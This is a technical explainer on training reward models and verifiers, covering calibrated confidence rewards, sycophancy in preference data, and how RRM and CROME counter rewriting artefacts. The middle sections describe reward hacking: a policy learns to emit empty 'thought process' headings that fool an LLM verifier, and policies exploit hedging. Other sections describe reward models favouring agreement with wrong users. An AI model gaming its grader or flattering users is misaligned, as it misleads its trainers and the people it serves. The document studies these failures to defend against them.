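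It can do this even when it can't reliably tell whether an answer is right. Suppose a share p of the answers it rates as equally reliable are right. Confident wording is then chosen in a share p of their wording pairs. By the same calculation as for wrong labels, the loss is smallest when confident wording scores ln(p/(1 − p)) points higher than hedged wording. This difference is 2.20 if 90% of the answers are right and zero at 50%, and below that hedged wording scores higher. The reward for confidence therefore rises with the chance that the answer is right. But p is the share in the training data, so a set with too many wrong answers would train the reward model to favour hedging too often.

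### What calibrated pairs do to a policy

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, trained reward models on pairs of this kind and then optimised policies against them. They first showed that reward models usually gave a higher score to a response followed by a high confidence rating than to the same response followed by a low one, whether the response was good or bad. To correct this, they took ordinary preference pairs and attached random high and low ratings to both responses. The new loss was

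−log σ(r(y+, high) − r(y+, low)) − log σ(r(y−, low) − r(y−, high))

where the prompt is left out for brevity. It rewards high confidence in chosen responses and low confidence in rejected ones.

However, a rejected response may be correct but badly written, in which case the reward model learns to favour low confidence for a true statement. Leng and colleagues kept only pairs with clearly different scores, which probably reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Every prompt also contributes one chosen and one rejected response, so p is 50% overall, regardless of what share of the policy's answers is correct.

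They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The table shows its calibration error when it answered directly, without writing out its reasoning. To compute this error, one groups answers by stated confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting them by group size. Both trained policies saw the same prompts, some of which asked for a confidence rating.

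| Test | Before PPO | Ordinary reward model | Calibrated reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 46.1% | 54.8% | 39.9% |
| CommonsenseQA | 20.8% | 22.2% | 12.1% |
| SciQ | 9.3% | 9.6% | 2.7% |
| Professional knowledge | 43.1% | 49.5% | 38.5% |
| Object counting | 50.5% | 49.7% | 47.9% |
| GSM8K | 86.1% | 89.5% | 83.9% |

The calibrated reward model gave the lowest error on all six tests, and accuracy stayed about the same or improved. This is good evidence that what the reward model learned holds up under at least some optimisation. But the policy mostly learned to be less confident, rather than to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Averaged over the six tests, the chance that it gave a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one was 0.56, compared with 0.55 before PPO, 0.51 with the ordinary reward model and 0.5 for guessing. On GSM8K, the policy answered 12% of the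 questions correctly but reported about 96% confidence.

Fein and colleagues tried to correct the bias without retraining, by removing the direction associated with hedging. The edited reward models preferred direct wording when they had ranked the unhedged answers correctly and hedged wording when they had not. This suggests that the models already encoded some information about their own reliability, which their general bias against hedging had masked. The strength of the edit is difficult to set, though. In a related test with stated confidence levels, an edit at standard strength raised the correlation between preferred confidence and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 in one model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another.

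### Rewarding confidence directly

When a program can check the final answer, a developer can skip the reward model and set the four scores by hand. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) gives 5 points for a right answer without an uncertainty marker, 3.5 for a right answer with one, 0 for a wrong answer with one, and −2 for a wrong answer without one. A policy with probability p of being right averages 7p − 2 points without the marker and 3.5p with it, so adding the marker scores better whenever p is below about 57%.

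A reward can also depend on q, the probability the policy states that its answer is right. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a reward by Damani and colleagues that gives 1 − (q − 1)² points for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one. If the true probability of a right answer is p, the expected reward is highest at q = p, where it equals p². The policy therefore gets a higher reward both by stating its true confidence and by getting more answers right. In experiments with a 3-billion-parameter model, *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found that rewarding correctness alone produced overconfidence, while rewards based on this squared error gave good calibration.

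An image-captioning policy can also exploit hedging by adding "possibly" to every claim to avoid penalties for errors. To prevent this, *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) allows each caption a number of hedges that grows with its length, and multiplies the reward by about 0.905 for each hedge beyond that. Five extra hedges cut the reward by 39%. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) labels some of its examples of reward hacking "overly cautious" and others "overly verbose", so penalizing only one of these still lets a policy exploit the other.

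### When agreement is appropriate

Flattery needs the same care as hedging. A good answer agrees with a user who says that Curie won two Nobel Prizes, but not with one who says she won three. If GPT-4o adds agreement to a rejected answer without considering whether the user is right, the preference label is usually still correct, because the answer was already worse than the chosen one. But the reward model may learn to penalise all agreement.

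Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, call agreement sycophantic only when the user's claim calls for correction, qualification or resistance. They had a language model grade how strongly responses in three preference datasets validated the user. The table gives the share of pairs in which the preferred response was more validating, minus the share in which it was less so, in percentage points:

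| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Annotators favoured agreement only modestly overall, and often where it was appropriate. The main exception was Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote on chatbots' answers. They strongly preferred validation of invalid moral or interpersonal claims. Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train reward models on these datasets, so the figures describe the labels, not what a reward model would learn from them. Still, the figures are a reason to check agreement separately for valid and invalid claims before adding flattering responses as negatives.

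Hedging can also hide agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues count it as a possible form of sycophancy, for example when a response to a false claim says only that opinions differ. A reward model that simply favoured hedges would encourage such responses.

Reward models don't reliably separate agreement from correctness. Fein and colleagues took questions that each reward model had answered correctly and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models then preferred the answer that agreed with the user in 24% to 63% of cases. Removing a single direction for agreement didn't solve the problem, because it also reduced agreement with users who were right, or caused other harm. Training pairs would need to cover both situations, with the agreeing answer chosen when the user is right and rejected when the user is wrong.

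## Do reward models learn to reject truncated and empty answers?

Several strong language models accepted answers that end before saying anything useful. Such answers should be easy to reject because they are always bad, unlike hedging and agreement, which are sometimes appropriate. The attempt to correct these models' mistake is the clearest case of building flawed responses to match an exploit that a policy had already found.

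### An exploit that appeared during training

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, noticed the problem when a reinforcement learning run failed. They were training a policy, Qwen2.5-7B, on 30,000 questions with known answers. The reward came from a verifier, a language model that reads the question, the response and a reference answer, then outputs YES if the response matches the reference and NO otherwise. Partway through training, the policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. On 5,000 new questions, 94% of its responses contained only a heading that announced a thought process. The verifier, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted about 90% of the policy's responses.

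Other models also accepted responses without content. Zhao and colleagues tested ten such responses. Four were blank or a single punctuation mark, and six were short phrases that introduce a solution. The false positive rate, which is the share of these responses that a verifier accepts, averaged 80.6% for Llama 3 70B, 66.8% for Qwen2.5-72B, 14.6% for GPT-4o and 12.4% for Claude 4 Sonnet across five sets of questions.

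They suspect large models solve the question themselves and then compare the reference with their own solution instead of with the response. When they removed the question from the prompt, Qwen2.5-72B's rate fell from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH. On NaturalReasoning, a set of open-ended questions from many fields, it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, so the explanation seems to fit mathematics better.

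A verifier can get better at grading ordinary answers and still accept nonsense. In *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), fine-tuning raised a small verifier's precision from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall from 0.49 to 0.62 on a fixed test, but it also made the verifier more likely to accept meaningless symbols. After about 450 iterations of reinforcement learning, the policy was earning rewards for single characters and gibberish.

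### Training on first sentences

Zhao and colleagues started from a public set of 160,000 examples. Each contains a question, a reference answer, a response from Qwen2.5-7B and a YES or NO label from Qwen2.5-72B. They drew 20,000 of the questions at random and had GPT-4o-mini solve them step by step, with each sentence on its own line. They kept only the first sentence of each solution and labelled it NO. One of these sentences says that solving the problem requires finding the mode, median and average of the students' donations.

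They then added the 20,000 negatives to the original 160,000 examples, so the negatives made up 11% of the training data. None of the negatives matched the ten test responses. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on this mixture and called the results Master-RM.

Unlike the reward models in earlier sections, these verifiers output a verdict instead of a score and learn from single labelled responses instead of preference pairs. A truncated answer is therefore not paired with a near-identical response whose gradient could cancel its own.

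The fairest comparison is with Multi-sub RM, an earlier verifier that started from the same 7-billion-parameter model and learned from the same 160,000 examples without the added negatives. The table gives average false positive rates for the ten empty responses:

| Questions | Original 7B model | Multi-sub RM, 7B | Master-RM, 7B | Master-RM, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-subject | 9.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
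| NaturalReasoning | 15.2% | 5.2% | 0.7% | 3.6% |
| GSM8K | 12.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| MATH | 22.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| AIME | 3.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.6% | 1.1% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Worst single case | 31.0% | 11.5% | 2.9% | 5.4% |

Most of the improvement came before the new negatives were added, when ordinary judging data, and perhaps a different prompt, brought the average down from 12.6% to 1.1%. Adding the first sentences as negatives made a clear difference only on NaturalReasoning, where few other errors remained. The larger model, with 32 billion parameters, did slightly worse than the smaller one, and there is no version of it trained without the negatives for comparison.

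Adding so many NO labels could have made the verifier too strict. To check, Zhao and colleagues used Cohen's kappa to measure agreement on ordinary responses. Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. If two graders each approve half the responses, a kappa of 0.9 means they agree on 95% of them.

| Verifier | Kappa with GPT-4o (2,500 responses) | Kappa with people (500 responses) |
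|---|---|---|
| Multi-sub RM, 7B | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Master-RM, 7B | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Master-RM, 32B | 0.89 | 0.87 |

The people were five of the paper's authors. At 7 billion parameters, the extra negatives did almost no harm. All of these results come from fixed sets of responses, and Zhao and colleagues don't report training a policy against Master-RM.

### Why this case is favourable

Labels for truncated and empty answers are much more reliable than labels for requested factual errors. The first sentence of a step-by-step solution rarely contains the final answer, although it might for a very easy question.

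The defect is also visible in the text. A verifier can detect that a response gives no dates without any knowledge of Marie Curie, but it can't detect an invented citation without knowledge of the literature. Here the verifier is also given the reference answer, which an ordinary reward model lacks.

Finally, the exploit was already known from the failed run. The policy had settled on a few phrases that open a solution, and GPT-4o-mini could produce thousands of similar openings. A developer who hasn't yet seen the exploit has to guess which flawed responses to generate.

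### Unfamiliar empty answers

A later test suggests that the added negatives did little beyond the exploit they were built for. Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, searched for other short strings that general-purpose models wrongly accept as correct answers. They gave these strings to Multi-sub RM and Master-RM, and counted the questions on which at least one string was enough to get a YES:

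| Questions | Ten known responses: Multi-sub RM | Ten known responses: Master-RM | New strings: Multi-sub RM | New strings: Master-RM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 0.00% | 0.00% | 2.25% | 2.25% |
| MATH | 0.55% | 0.00% | 10.77% | 9.63% |
| GSM8K | 0.00% | 0.00% | 9.18% | 8.86% |
| Multi-subject | 0.63% | 0.02% | 2.48% | 2.33% |

On the new strings, the two verifiers perform nearly the same. These rates overstate the practical danger, because a question counts if the verifier accepts even one string. Many of the strings were also fragments of chat formatting, which look nothing like the first sentence of a solution. When Li and colleagues appended the strings to a wrong solution instead of using them alone, both verifiers rejected every response.

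A wider range of negatives may work better. Li and colleagues retrained another verifier, Qwen3-30B, on 10,000 examples, half of them negatives, including bare strings, realistic wrong answers, and strings placed inside plausible solutions. They then trained a small policy on MATH problems ten times with the original verifier and ten times with the retrained one. Five of the runs with the original verifier produced at least 200 false positives each, compared with none of the runs with the retrained one. Across these runs and a matching set on GSM8K, the original verifier accepted 11,594 empty responses and the retrained one accepted 74. Two of the ten MATH runs with the retrained verifier still ended with responses averaging under 30 words, so the policy's answers could shrink even without many false rewards.

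How much a remaining weakness matters depends on the policy as well as the verifier. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, multiply the rate at which a policy writes a given kind of empty answer by the rate at which the verifier accepts it. With 256 responses per training step, this gives the expected number of false rewards per step:

exposure = 256 × (share of responses of this kind) × (false positive rate)

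In one study, researchers fine-tuned policies to write 14 kinds of worthless answer at different rates, then trained them against seven verifiers. In all 12 main runs where the policy began to exploit the verifier, the first kind to spread was the one with the highest exposure. That kind also had the highest false positive rate in only six of those runs. No kind spread in the main runs if its exposure started below 1.92.

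At that threshold, in the worst cases above, a policy would have to write the empty answer in about 7% of its responses to exploit Multi-sub RM and in about 26% to exploit Master-RM. These figures are rough because Lyu and colleagues tested neither verifier. Also, in some of their later runs, after one kind of answer had spread, a second kind took over from a lower starting exposure.

The policy exploited the verifier only on hard questions, those it had originally solved once or twice in eight attempts. On such a question, an empty answer that the verifier accepts may be the only rewarded response in its group, so the update strongly reinforces it. A developer who tests a verifier only on easy questions could miss the problem.

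### Answers that stop just before the conclusion

Master-RM's negatives contain only the openings of responses, so they don't cover responses that work through most of a problem and stop just before the answer, like the Curie answer cut off after "1911 −".

This defect is harder to detect because the facts are right, the style is unchanged, and a capable model can easily fill in the missing conclusion. Li and colleagues saw this happen when their reward came from General-Verifier, which writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. If a response was cut off or contained no answer, the verifier supplied an answer in its own reasoning and then approved the response. All five runs collapsed, with false positives making up about half of the 8,000 responses in each.

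The labels are also less certain. Without its last sentence, the Curie answer still gives both dates, so the user can do the subtraction. For questions with a checkable answer, a program can confirm that the final answer appears in the full response but not in the truncated one. For an essay or a piece of advice, someone has to judge whether the missing part mattered.

### How much depends on the end of an answer?

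Ordinary preference data may give a reward model little reason to pay attention to endings. Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Shallow Preference Signals*, cut both responses in every training pair to the same fraction of their original length. They trained reward models with 2 billion parameters on the cut pairs and tested them on RewardBench. The last row uses responses written by people, and the others use responses mostly written by models:

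| Training pairs | Full responses | First 50% | First 40% | First 33% | First 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 75.9% | 75.9% | 76.4% | 70.0% | 69.9% |
| UltraFeedback | 73.9% | 73.3% | 71.9% | 70.2% | 63.6% |
| RLHFlow | 66.0% | 72.2% | 69.7% | 62.4% | 55.6% |
| SHP | 70.1% | 70.6% | 69.9% | 68.8% | 67.1% |

Removing the second half of every response made almost no difference to the overall result for three of the datasets and improved it for RLHFlow. But accuracy fell in some categories. With Skywork, truncation lowered accuracy on ordinary chat from 80.7% to 73.2%, while raising accuracy on reasoning.

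The experiment shows that the beginnings of responses usually contain enough information to learn a ranking that does well on RewardBench, but not that a reward model trained on full responses ignores their endings. Cutting responses by a fixed fraction also keeps the longer ones longer than the shorter ones. Qi and colleagues warn that training on cut responses may improve benchmark scores while moving models further from what people value.

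A reward model probably won't learn to reject answers with missing endings from ordinary pairs, and a standard test set may not reveal this failure. If the two answers in a pair differ only in the ending, the model has to use the ending to tell them apart.

### Avoiding a preference for length

If every rejected response is a shortened copy of the chosen one, a reward model can rank all the pairs correctly by length alone. Training on these pairs then strengthens the preference for longer responses that developers are trying to remove elsewhere.

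The way reward models usually compute scores makes this more likely. Most read the score from the representation of the last token, which depends only on the text before it. For a response of T tokens cut after token t, the margin is therefore

r(x, first T tokens) − r(x, first t tokens)

which is the amount the score rises between the cut and the end. With cuts at many different points, one simple way to lower the loss is to let the score rise steadily as the text gets longer. A policy could exploit this by continuing to write after it has answered the question.

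Suppose a developer has 100,000 ordinary pairs in which the longer response wins half the time, and adds 20,000 pairs in which a complete response beats a shorter, truncated one. The longer response now wins 58% of the time. A reward model given only which response was longer would minimise the loss by scoring that response 0.34 points higher. Adding another 20,000 pairs in which a short, complete answer beats a longer, incomplete one brings the share back to 50%.

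For the Curie question, the chosen answer in such a pair could be "Physics in 1903 and chemistry in 1911, eight years apart." The rejected answer would be the longer sound answer without its last sentence. To rank this pair correctly, the reward model has to detect that the longer answer leaves out the gap between the prizes. Training needs both kinds of pair, because pairs with short chosen answers alone would teach a preference for brevity. Some cuts should also fall at the end of a sentence, or the reward model could learn to rely on whether the answer ends with a full stop.

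Master-RM doesn't seem to have learned to reject short answers. Li and colleagues gave it correct reference answers preceded by untidy text, and it accepted 99.75% of them, compared with 99.25% for Multi-sub RM. This result may not carry over to ordinary reward models, because Master-RM is a verifier and can match a short answer against the reference, while they have to decide from the prompt alone whether anything is missing. Comparing an ordinary reward model's scores for short complete answers before and after training on truncated ones would help show whether it has learned to penalize short answers.

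## Does the reward model learn the defect or the traces of the rewriting?

Truncating an answer also shortens it, so a reward model can learn to penalise shortness instead of the missing ending. Most ways of making flawed responses carry a similar risk. A language model that inserts an error into an answer may also make the prose more formal, remove the formatting or add a stock opening. If these traces appear only in the rejected responses, a reward model can lower its loss by penalising them. It will then penalise the same error less when a policy makes it on its own, because the traces are absent.

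The global-warming example from CROME, the method by Srivastava and colleagues that changes one quality of a response at a time, shows the problem. In the version with degraded accuracy, greenhouse gases "make the sky brighter" and cleared land "becomes smoother". The less concise version opens with "Sure, I can definitely help you with that!" A reward model could rank both pairs correctly by penalising absurd claims and chatty openings, and still miss a plausible error or a long-winded paragraph.

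### How the penalty divides

Suppose a reward model sees only two features of a response, the size of its defect d and the size of its trace t, and computes

score = −a·d − b·t

where the penalties a and b start at zero. The chosen response has neither feature. The rejected response has a defect of size 1 and a trace of size s, so the margin is a + bs. Each training step changes a and b in proportion to the sizes of the two features, so b is always s times a. When the margin reaches 4,

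a = 4/(1 + s²) and b = 4s/(1 + s²)

| Size of trace | Defect penalty a | Trace penalty b | Margin on training pairs | Points lost by a policy's own flawed answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 4 | 0.4 |

The policy's answer in the last column has the defect but not the trace. This answer loses half as many points as the rejected responses did in training if the trace is as large as the defect, and a tenth as many if the trace is three times as large. Even a small bonus for a confident tone could outweigh the smaller penalty.

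All three reward models have a margin of 4 on new pairs made by the same method, so testing on such pairs can't distinguish them. The training loss can't either, because it is the same for any a and b that add up to the same margin.

Real reward models are not linear, and they start from a language model that already represents some defects well, so the numbers only illustrate the direction of the effect. A large trace is still plausible, because a wrong date affects a few tokens, while a model that rewrites the whole answer can change every sentence. Changes that vary at random from pair to pair mostly cancel out in training, but the rewriting model's consistent changes add up. Editing by rule is the safest method in this respect.

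### Adding neutral pairs

A neutral pair can move the penalty back to the defect. To make one, a developer asks the same model to rewrite a sound answer without making it worse, then labels the original and the rewrite as equally good. The pair contains the trace but not the defect. With Δ for the difference between the two scores, the usual loss for a tie is

−½[log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)]

This is smallest at Δ = 0. Its slope is σ(Δ) − ½, so the pull towards equal scores grows with the gap between them.

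In the linear example, Δ is the trace's contribution to the margin, bs. Suppose the developer adds one neutral pair for every flawed one and again trains from zero until the margin on the flawed pairs is 4. The defect's penalty is then about 3.9 and the trace contributes less than 0.1 points, whether the trace has size 1 or 3. This training takes more than twice as many steps as training without the neutral pairs when the trace has size 1, and more than ten times as many when it has size 3, because the reward model can no longer widen the margin by penalising the trace. A developer who stopped after the usual number of steps would see a smaller margin on the flawed pairs and might wrongly conclude that the neutral pairs had done harm.

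Neutral pairs work only if the rewrite preserves the response's quality. If the rewriting model drops a date while paraphrasing, the tie label teaches the reward model that the date doesn't matter.

### Rewriting both answers

A developer can also put the traces of rewriting in both answers. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) do this in *RATE* to measure how much a quality affects a reward model's scores. They rewrite a response to change the quality, rewrite the result to change it back, and compare the scores of the two rewrites. They leave the original out of the comparison because, as Srivastava and colleagues report, rewriting often makes unrequested changes, such as making a text more formal or removing its HTML tags.

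Suppose a specific answer about Marie Curie scores 10, vagueness lowers the score by 2 points, and the trace of rewriting lowers it by 1. The vague rewrite scores 7, so comparing it with the original would suggest that vagueness lowers the score by 3 points. Rewriting the vague version to be specific again gives an answer that scores 9, and the difference between the two rewrites is the correct 2 points. This method assumes that the trace lowers both scores equally. If the second rewrite adds traces that lower its score by another half point, the difference shrinks to 1.5.

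The same method would work for training pairs, with the restored answer as the chosen response and the vague one as the rejected response. In the linear example, the whole margin of 4 would then come from the defect. But it is hard to restore what the first rewrite removed. A model given only "in the early twentieth century" must supply the year from its own knowledge. If it is also given the original answer, it may copy that answer, which has no traces of rewriting.

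*PRISM* (2026) uses genuine later steps of a reasoning process as negatives, without rewriting them. These steps carry no traces of rewriting, but a reward model might still detect them by words like "therefore" or by a final answer.

### Borrowing answers from other prompts

RRM, the training method that Liu and colleagues derived from their causal account of preference labels, uses no rewriting either. For each prompt, it adds the chosen and rejected responses to two other prompts, drawn at random. Both of the prompt's own responses, including the rejected one, always beat responses to other prompts. Two responses to other prompts count as a tie. Each original pair yields 14 new comparisons, eight with a winner and six ties.

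Liu and colleagues applied the method to ordinary preference data, but it is easy to work out what it would do to a rewriting trace. Suppose every rejected response has the trace and no chosen response does:

| Comparison | Number | Winner | Response with the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen against rejected, same prompt | 1 | Chosen | Loses |
| Chosen against chosen from other prompts | 2 | Same prompt | Neither |
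| Chosen against rejected from other prompts | 2 | Same prompt | Loses |
| Rejected against chosen from other prompts | 2 | Same prompt | Wins |
| Rejected against rejected from other prompts | 2 | Same prompt | Both |
| Two responses from other prompts | 6 | Tie | One side in four of the six |

When only one response has the trace and there is a winner, the response with the trace now loses three times out of five instead of every time. A reward model whose only input was the trace would minimise its loss by subtracting ln(3/2) = 0.41 points for it, or 0.22 points with ties included. On the original pairs alone, increasing the penalty would always reduce the loss further.

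This calculation doesn't account for a reward model flexible enough to check first whether each response answers the prompt, and to use the trace only to separate two responses that do. Such a model would rank all the comparisons correctly and still penalise the trace in the cases that matter, where both responses answer the prompt.

Liu and colleagues tested RRM on an artefact they had planted, the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" in front of 10% of the chosen responses in the training data. They trained one reward model with RRM and one without. They then sampled 8 or 64 answers per prompt from a policy, added the phrase to a random 5% to 50% of them, and used each reward model to select the best answer. The ordinary model selected answers with the phrase more often than the RRM model did. This is good evidence that RRM's added comparisons weaken an artefact even when the method has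 no information about it. However, the phrase appeared in only a tenth of the chosen responses, whereas a rewriting trace could appear in nearly all the rejected ones.

The full experiment started from 700,000 preference pairs. Liu and colleagues ran the ordinary reward model on a random half of the new comparisons and kept those where its predicted probability differed from the label by at least 0.2, for a total of 2.4 million examples. On RewardBench's fixed pairs, average accuracy rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. Chat Hard rose from 51.5% to 65.6%, but Reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%.

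RRM also selected better answers. When each reward model picked the best of 64 answers, the length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 was 62.8% for RRM and 40.5% for the ordinary model. The ties contributed little. A policy trained on RRM's preferences had a win rate of 52.5%, compared with 51.7% when the reward model's training data left out the ties.

### Setting the same pair under another question

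CROME combines its rewritten pairs with ties, which are pairs whose two answers are labeled equally good. Srivastava and colleagues create the ties by placing both rewritten and original pairs under an unrelated question. In one example, two answers about the themes of *The Chances*, a seventeenth-century comedy, appear under a question about the difference between two kinds of serial port. Neither answer addresses that question, so the differences between them should not affect the score.

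This has an advantage over paraphrasing because the tied answers are taken unchanged from the flawed pair. They contain exactly the trace that the rewriting left, and there is no further rewrite that could damage the content.

The training loss adds the two kinds of pair together:

L = −Σ log σ(r(x, y+) − r(x, y−)) − λ Σ ½[log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)]

The first sum runs over the original and rewritten preference pairs and the second over the ties, with λ = 1 in the experiments. The paper's formula has the opposite sign in front of the second sum, presumably a misprint, since that would reward the model for separating tied answers.

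CROME also filters the ties by difficulty. It keeps a tie only if a baseline reward model gives one of the answers a probability above 0.7, which means scoring the two at least 0.85 points apart. The remaining ties are therefore those where the baseline has a preference that training should remove. Srivastava and colleagues generated about 20 times as many new pairs as there were originals, and their final training set was 3.5 times the size of the original. The rewriting cost about $120, compared with about $300 for a training run.

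A reward model that ignores the question gives a pair of responses the same margin under both questions. With equal numbers of preference pairs and ties, its loss is smallest at a margin of ln 3 ≈ 1.10, however the penalty is split between the defect and the traces of rewriting. To lower the loss further, the model's scores have to depend on the question.

That is the right lesson for an answer that leaves out what the user asked for, since the omission is a fault only under the original question. It is less obviously right for a false statement. An answer that dates Curie's chemistry prize to 1921 is false under any question, and the tie trains the reward model to overlook the error when the question is about something else. As with RRM, the reward model can also fit the ties without learning to ignore the traces of rewriting, because it can score two irrelevant answers alike and still penalise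 the traces when both answers are relevant. Labelling a paraphrase as a tie under its original question prevents this.

### A theorem without traces

The first version of the CROME paper, from June 2025, includes a theorem about why editing one quality at a time should help. Srivastava and colleagues describe each answer by k relevant qualities and ℓ superficial features, each of which is either present or absent. They assume that:

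- the true reward depends only on the relevant qualities, singly and in pairs, and most of the possible terms are zero;
- the learned reward can also use the superficial features and their combinations with the qualities;
- each rewrite flips one quality and leaves the other qualities as they were;
- no superficial feature changes as a result.

The learner then fits the differences in true reward between m rewrites and their originals, while keeping the sum of its coefficients' absolute values as small as possible. The error in the coefficients is roughly of the order

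‖θ_rest‖₁ · (1/k + √(log(k + ℓ)/m))

where ‖θ_rest‖₁ is the total size of the true coefficients outside the largest few, whose number is proportional to k. The number of superficial features appears only inside a logarithm. With five relevant qualities, going from 100 superficial features to 10,000 makes the square root only 1.4 times as large.

This is because a superficial feature that has the same value before and after the rewrite drops out when one subtracts the original from the rewrite, leaving only its combinations with the edited quality. But assuming that superficial features keep the same value amounts to assuming that rewriting leaves no trace, which is the case s = 0 in the linear example. In the same paper, Srivastava and colleagues write that they added ties because some superficial features do change along with the edited quality. The theorem doesn't cover the ties. It also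 assumes that the learner sees exact differences in reward, whereas preference labels give only their direction.

The published version of 2026 reduces the theorem to a short remark, so the case for CROME rests mainly on its experiments.

### Accuracy on ordinary and altered pairs

Srivastava and colleagues trained models with 9 billion parameters on UltraFeedback, using Gemini 2.0 Flash to write the variations. They used two designs. A pairwise model reads both answers together and outputs which is better, while an ordinary reward model scores each answer separately. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench, averaged over three training runs:

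| Model | Average | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise, plain | 81.2% | 97.9% | 63.6% | 77.5% | 85.9% |
| Pairwise, RRM | 82.5% | 97.1% | 71.1% | 74.7% | 87.3% |
| Pairwise, CROME | 87.8% | 97.5% | 72.3% | 87.1% | 94.4% |
| Separate scores, plain | 79.1% | 97.3% | 58.9% | 69.3% | 91.2% |
| Separate scores, RRM | 83.5% | 97.2% | 69.2% | 73.1% | 94.4% |
| Separate scores, CROME | 85.5% | 96.3% | 65.8% | 84.1% | 95.7% |

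The rejected answers in RewardBench did not come from CROME's rewriting, so a reward model that had learned only to recognise Gemini's editing habits should have gained almost nothing there. Since CROME's model did gain, it must be responding at least partly to real defects.

The gain is uneven. Among models that score answers separately, CROME beats RRM by only 2 points on average, and without Safety its average would be lower than RRM's. It also does worse than RRM on Chat Hard. On RewardBench 2, a newer and harder test, CROME scored 65.3% on factuality, compared with 58.7% for the plain model and 55.8% for RRM. This is some evidence that training on ties under unrelated questions doesn't make the model indifferent to false statements. But CROME scored about two points below the plain model on both mathematics and precise instructions.

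More data alone doesn't explain the gain over RRM. Giving RRM 50% more examples, to compensate for the resources CROME uses for rewriting, left its average at 82.6%. Copying the model that wrote the variations doesn't fully explain the gain either, since Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 85.0% when judging the pairs directly. Srivastava and colleagues also report better results when the reward models are used to select answers or train a policy.

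One analysis examines response length, the most familiar superficial feature. In 761 RewardBench pairs, the correct answer is at least 100 tokens shorter than the wrong one. The plain pairwise model ranked 63.5% of these pairs correctly, RRM 67.7% and CROME 83.2%. Part of CROME's lead may again come from the Safety gain, because a refusal is usually much shorter than a harmful answer.

reWordBench, by Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), is a stricter test of superficial features. It alters RewardBench pairs in ways that should not change the ranking. Some alterations put quotation marks around the text, add spaces around punctuation or append a made-up Twitter handle. Others paraphrase the text, translate it into Spanish and back, or put a known jailbreak prompt in front of a harmful request. Wu and colleagues had not released the data, so Srivastava and colleagues rebuilt it with other models.

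On 23 of these transformations, the pairwise CROME model averaged 73.1% and RRM 63.9%. CROME did better on 21 of the 23, but about 60% of its total net gain came from three of the four jailbreak prompts, where it gained 28 to 51 points over RRM. The median gain across the transformations was 5.6 points, which is probably a better guide to CROME's effect on ordinary changes of wording.

The large exception is appended code, where each program in a pair has the other program added after it. The added code never runs, because the first program has already returned its result, so the ranking should stay the same. CROME's accuracy was 31 points below RRM's on this transformation. CROME's rewrites often make an answer worse by adding irrelevant material, so the reward model may have learned to react to such material whether or not it matters. But with a different base model, Qwen2.5-7B, CROME's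 accuracy was 20 points above RRM's on the same transformation.

For models that score answers separately, the gain over RRM was smaller, from 65.7% to 69.8% on average, with improvements on 15 of the 23 transformations.

### Which pairs did the work?

Srivastava and colleagues also ran a version of CROME that rewrote answers to change five superficial qualities: emoji, length, formatting, fluency, and active or passive voice. This control is useful because it presumably leaves many of the same rewriting traces but changes nothing that matters. If the traces were responsible for CROME's gain, the control should have done about as well.

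The control did clearly worse than CROME, but the size of the gap is uncertain because the chart's labels don't fit its axis. The axis gives accuracy relative to the plain model, but the label for the average is +4.6 points, and CROME beat the plain model by 6.6. The labels more likely show CROME's lead over the control. If so, the control scored about 83.2%, two points above the plain model, and roughly 70% of CROME's gain depended on choosing qualities that matter. The other 30% could come from the ties, the filtering or more varied data.

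Another experiment compared different kinds of tie. Besides setting pairs under an unrelated question, Srivastava and colleagues tried paraphrases, which are the neutral pairs of the linear example. They also tried matched answers, in which a model rewrites the worse answer to have the same content as the better one while keeping its own style. The table gives the gain over RRM in percentage points, reading the labels in the order of the chart's legend:

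| Ties added to the rewritten pairs | RewardBench average | Chat Hard | Reasoning | reWordBench average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +3.5 | −7.0 | +7.0 | +9.2 |
| Unrelated question | +5.4 | +0.7 | +7.2 | +8.1 |
| Paraphrase | +3.3 | −7.6 | +6.8 | +9.9 |
| Matched answer | +3.4 | −5.3 | +4.5 | +12.5 |
| Unrelated question and matched answer | +4.6 | −1.1 | +5.7 | +11.3 |

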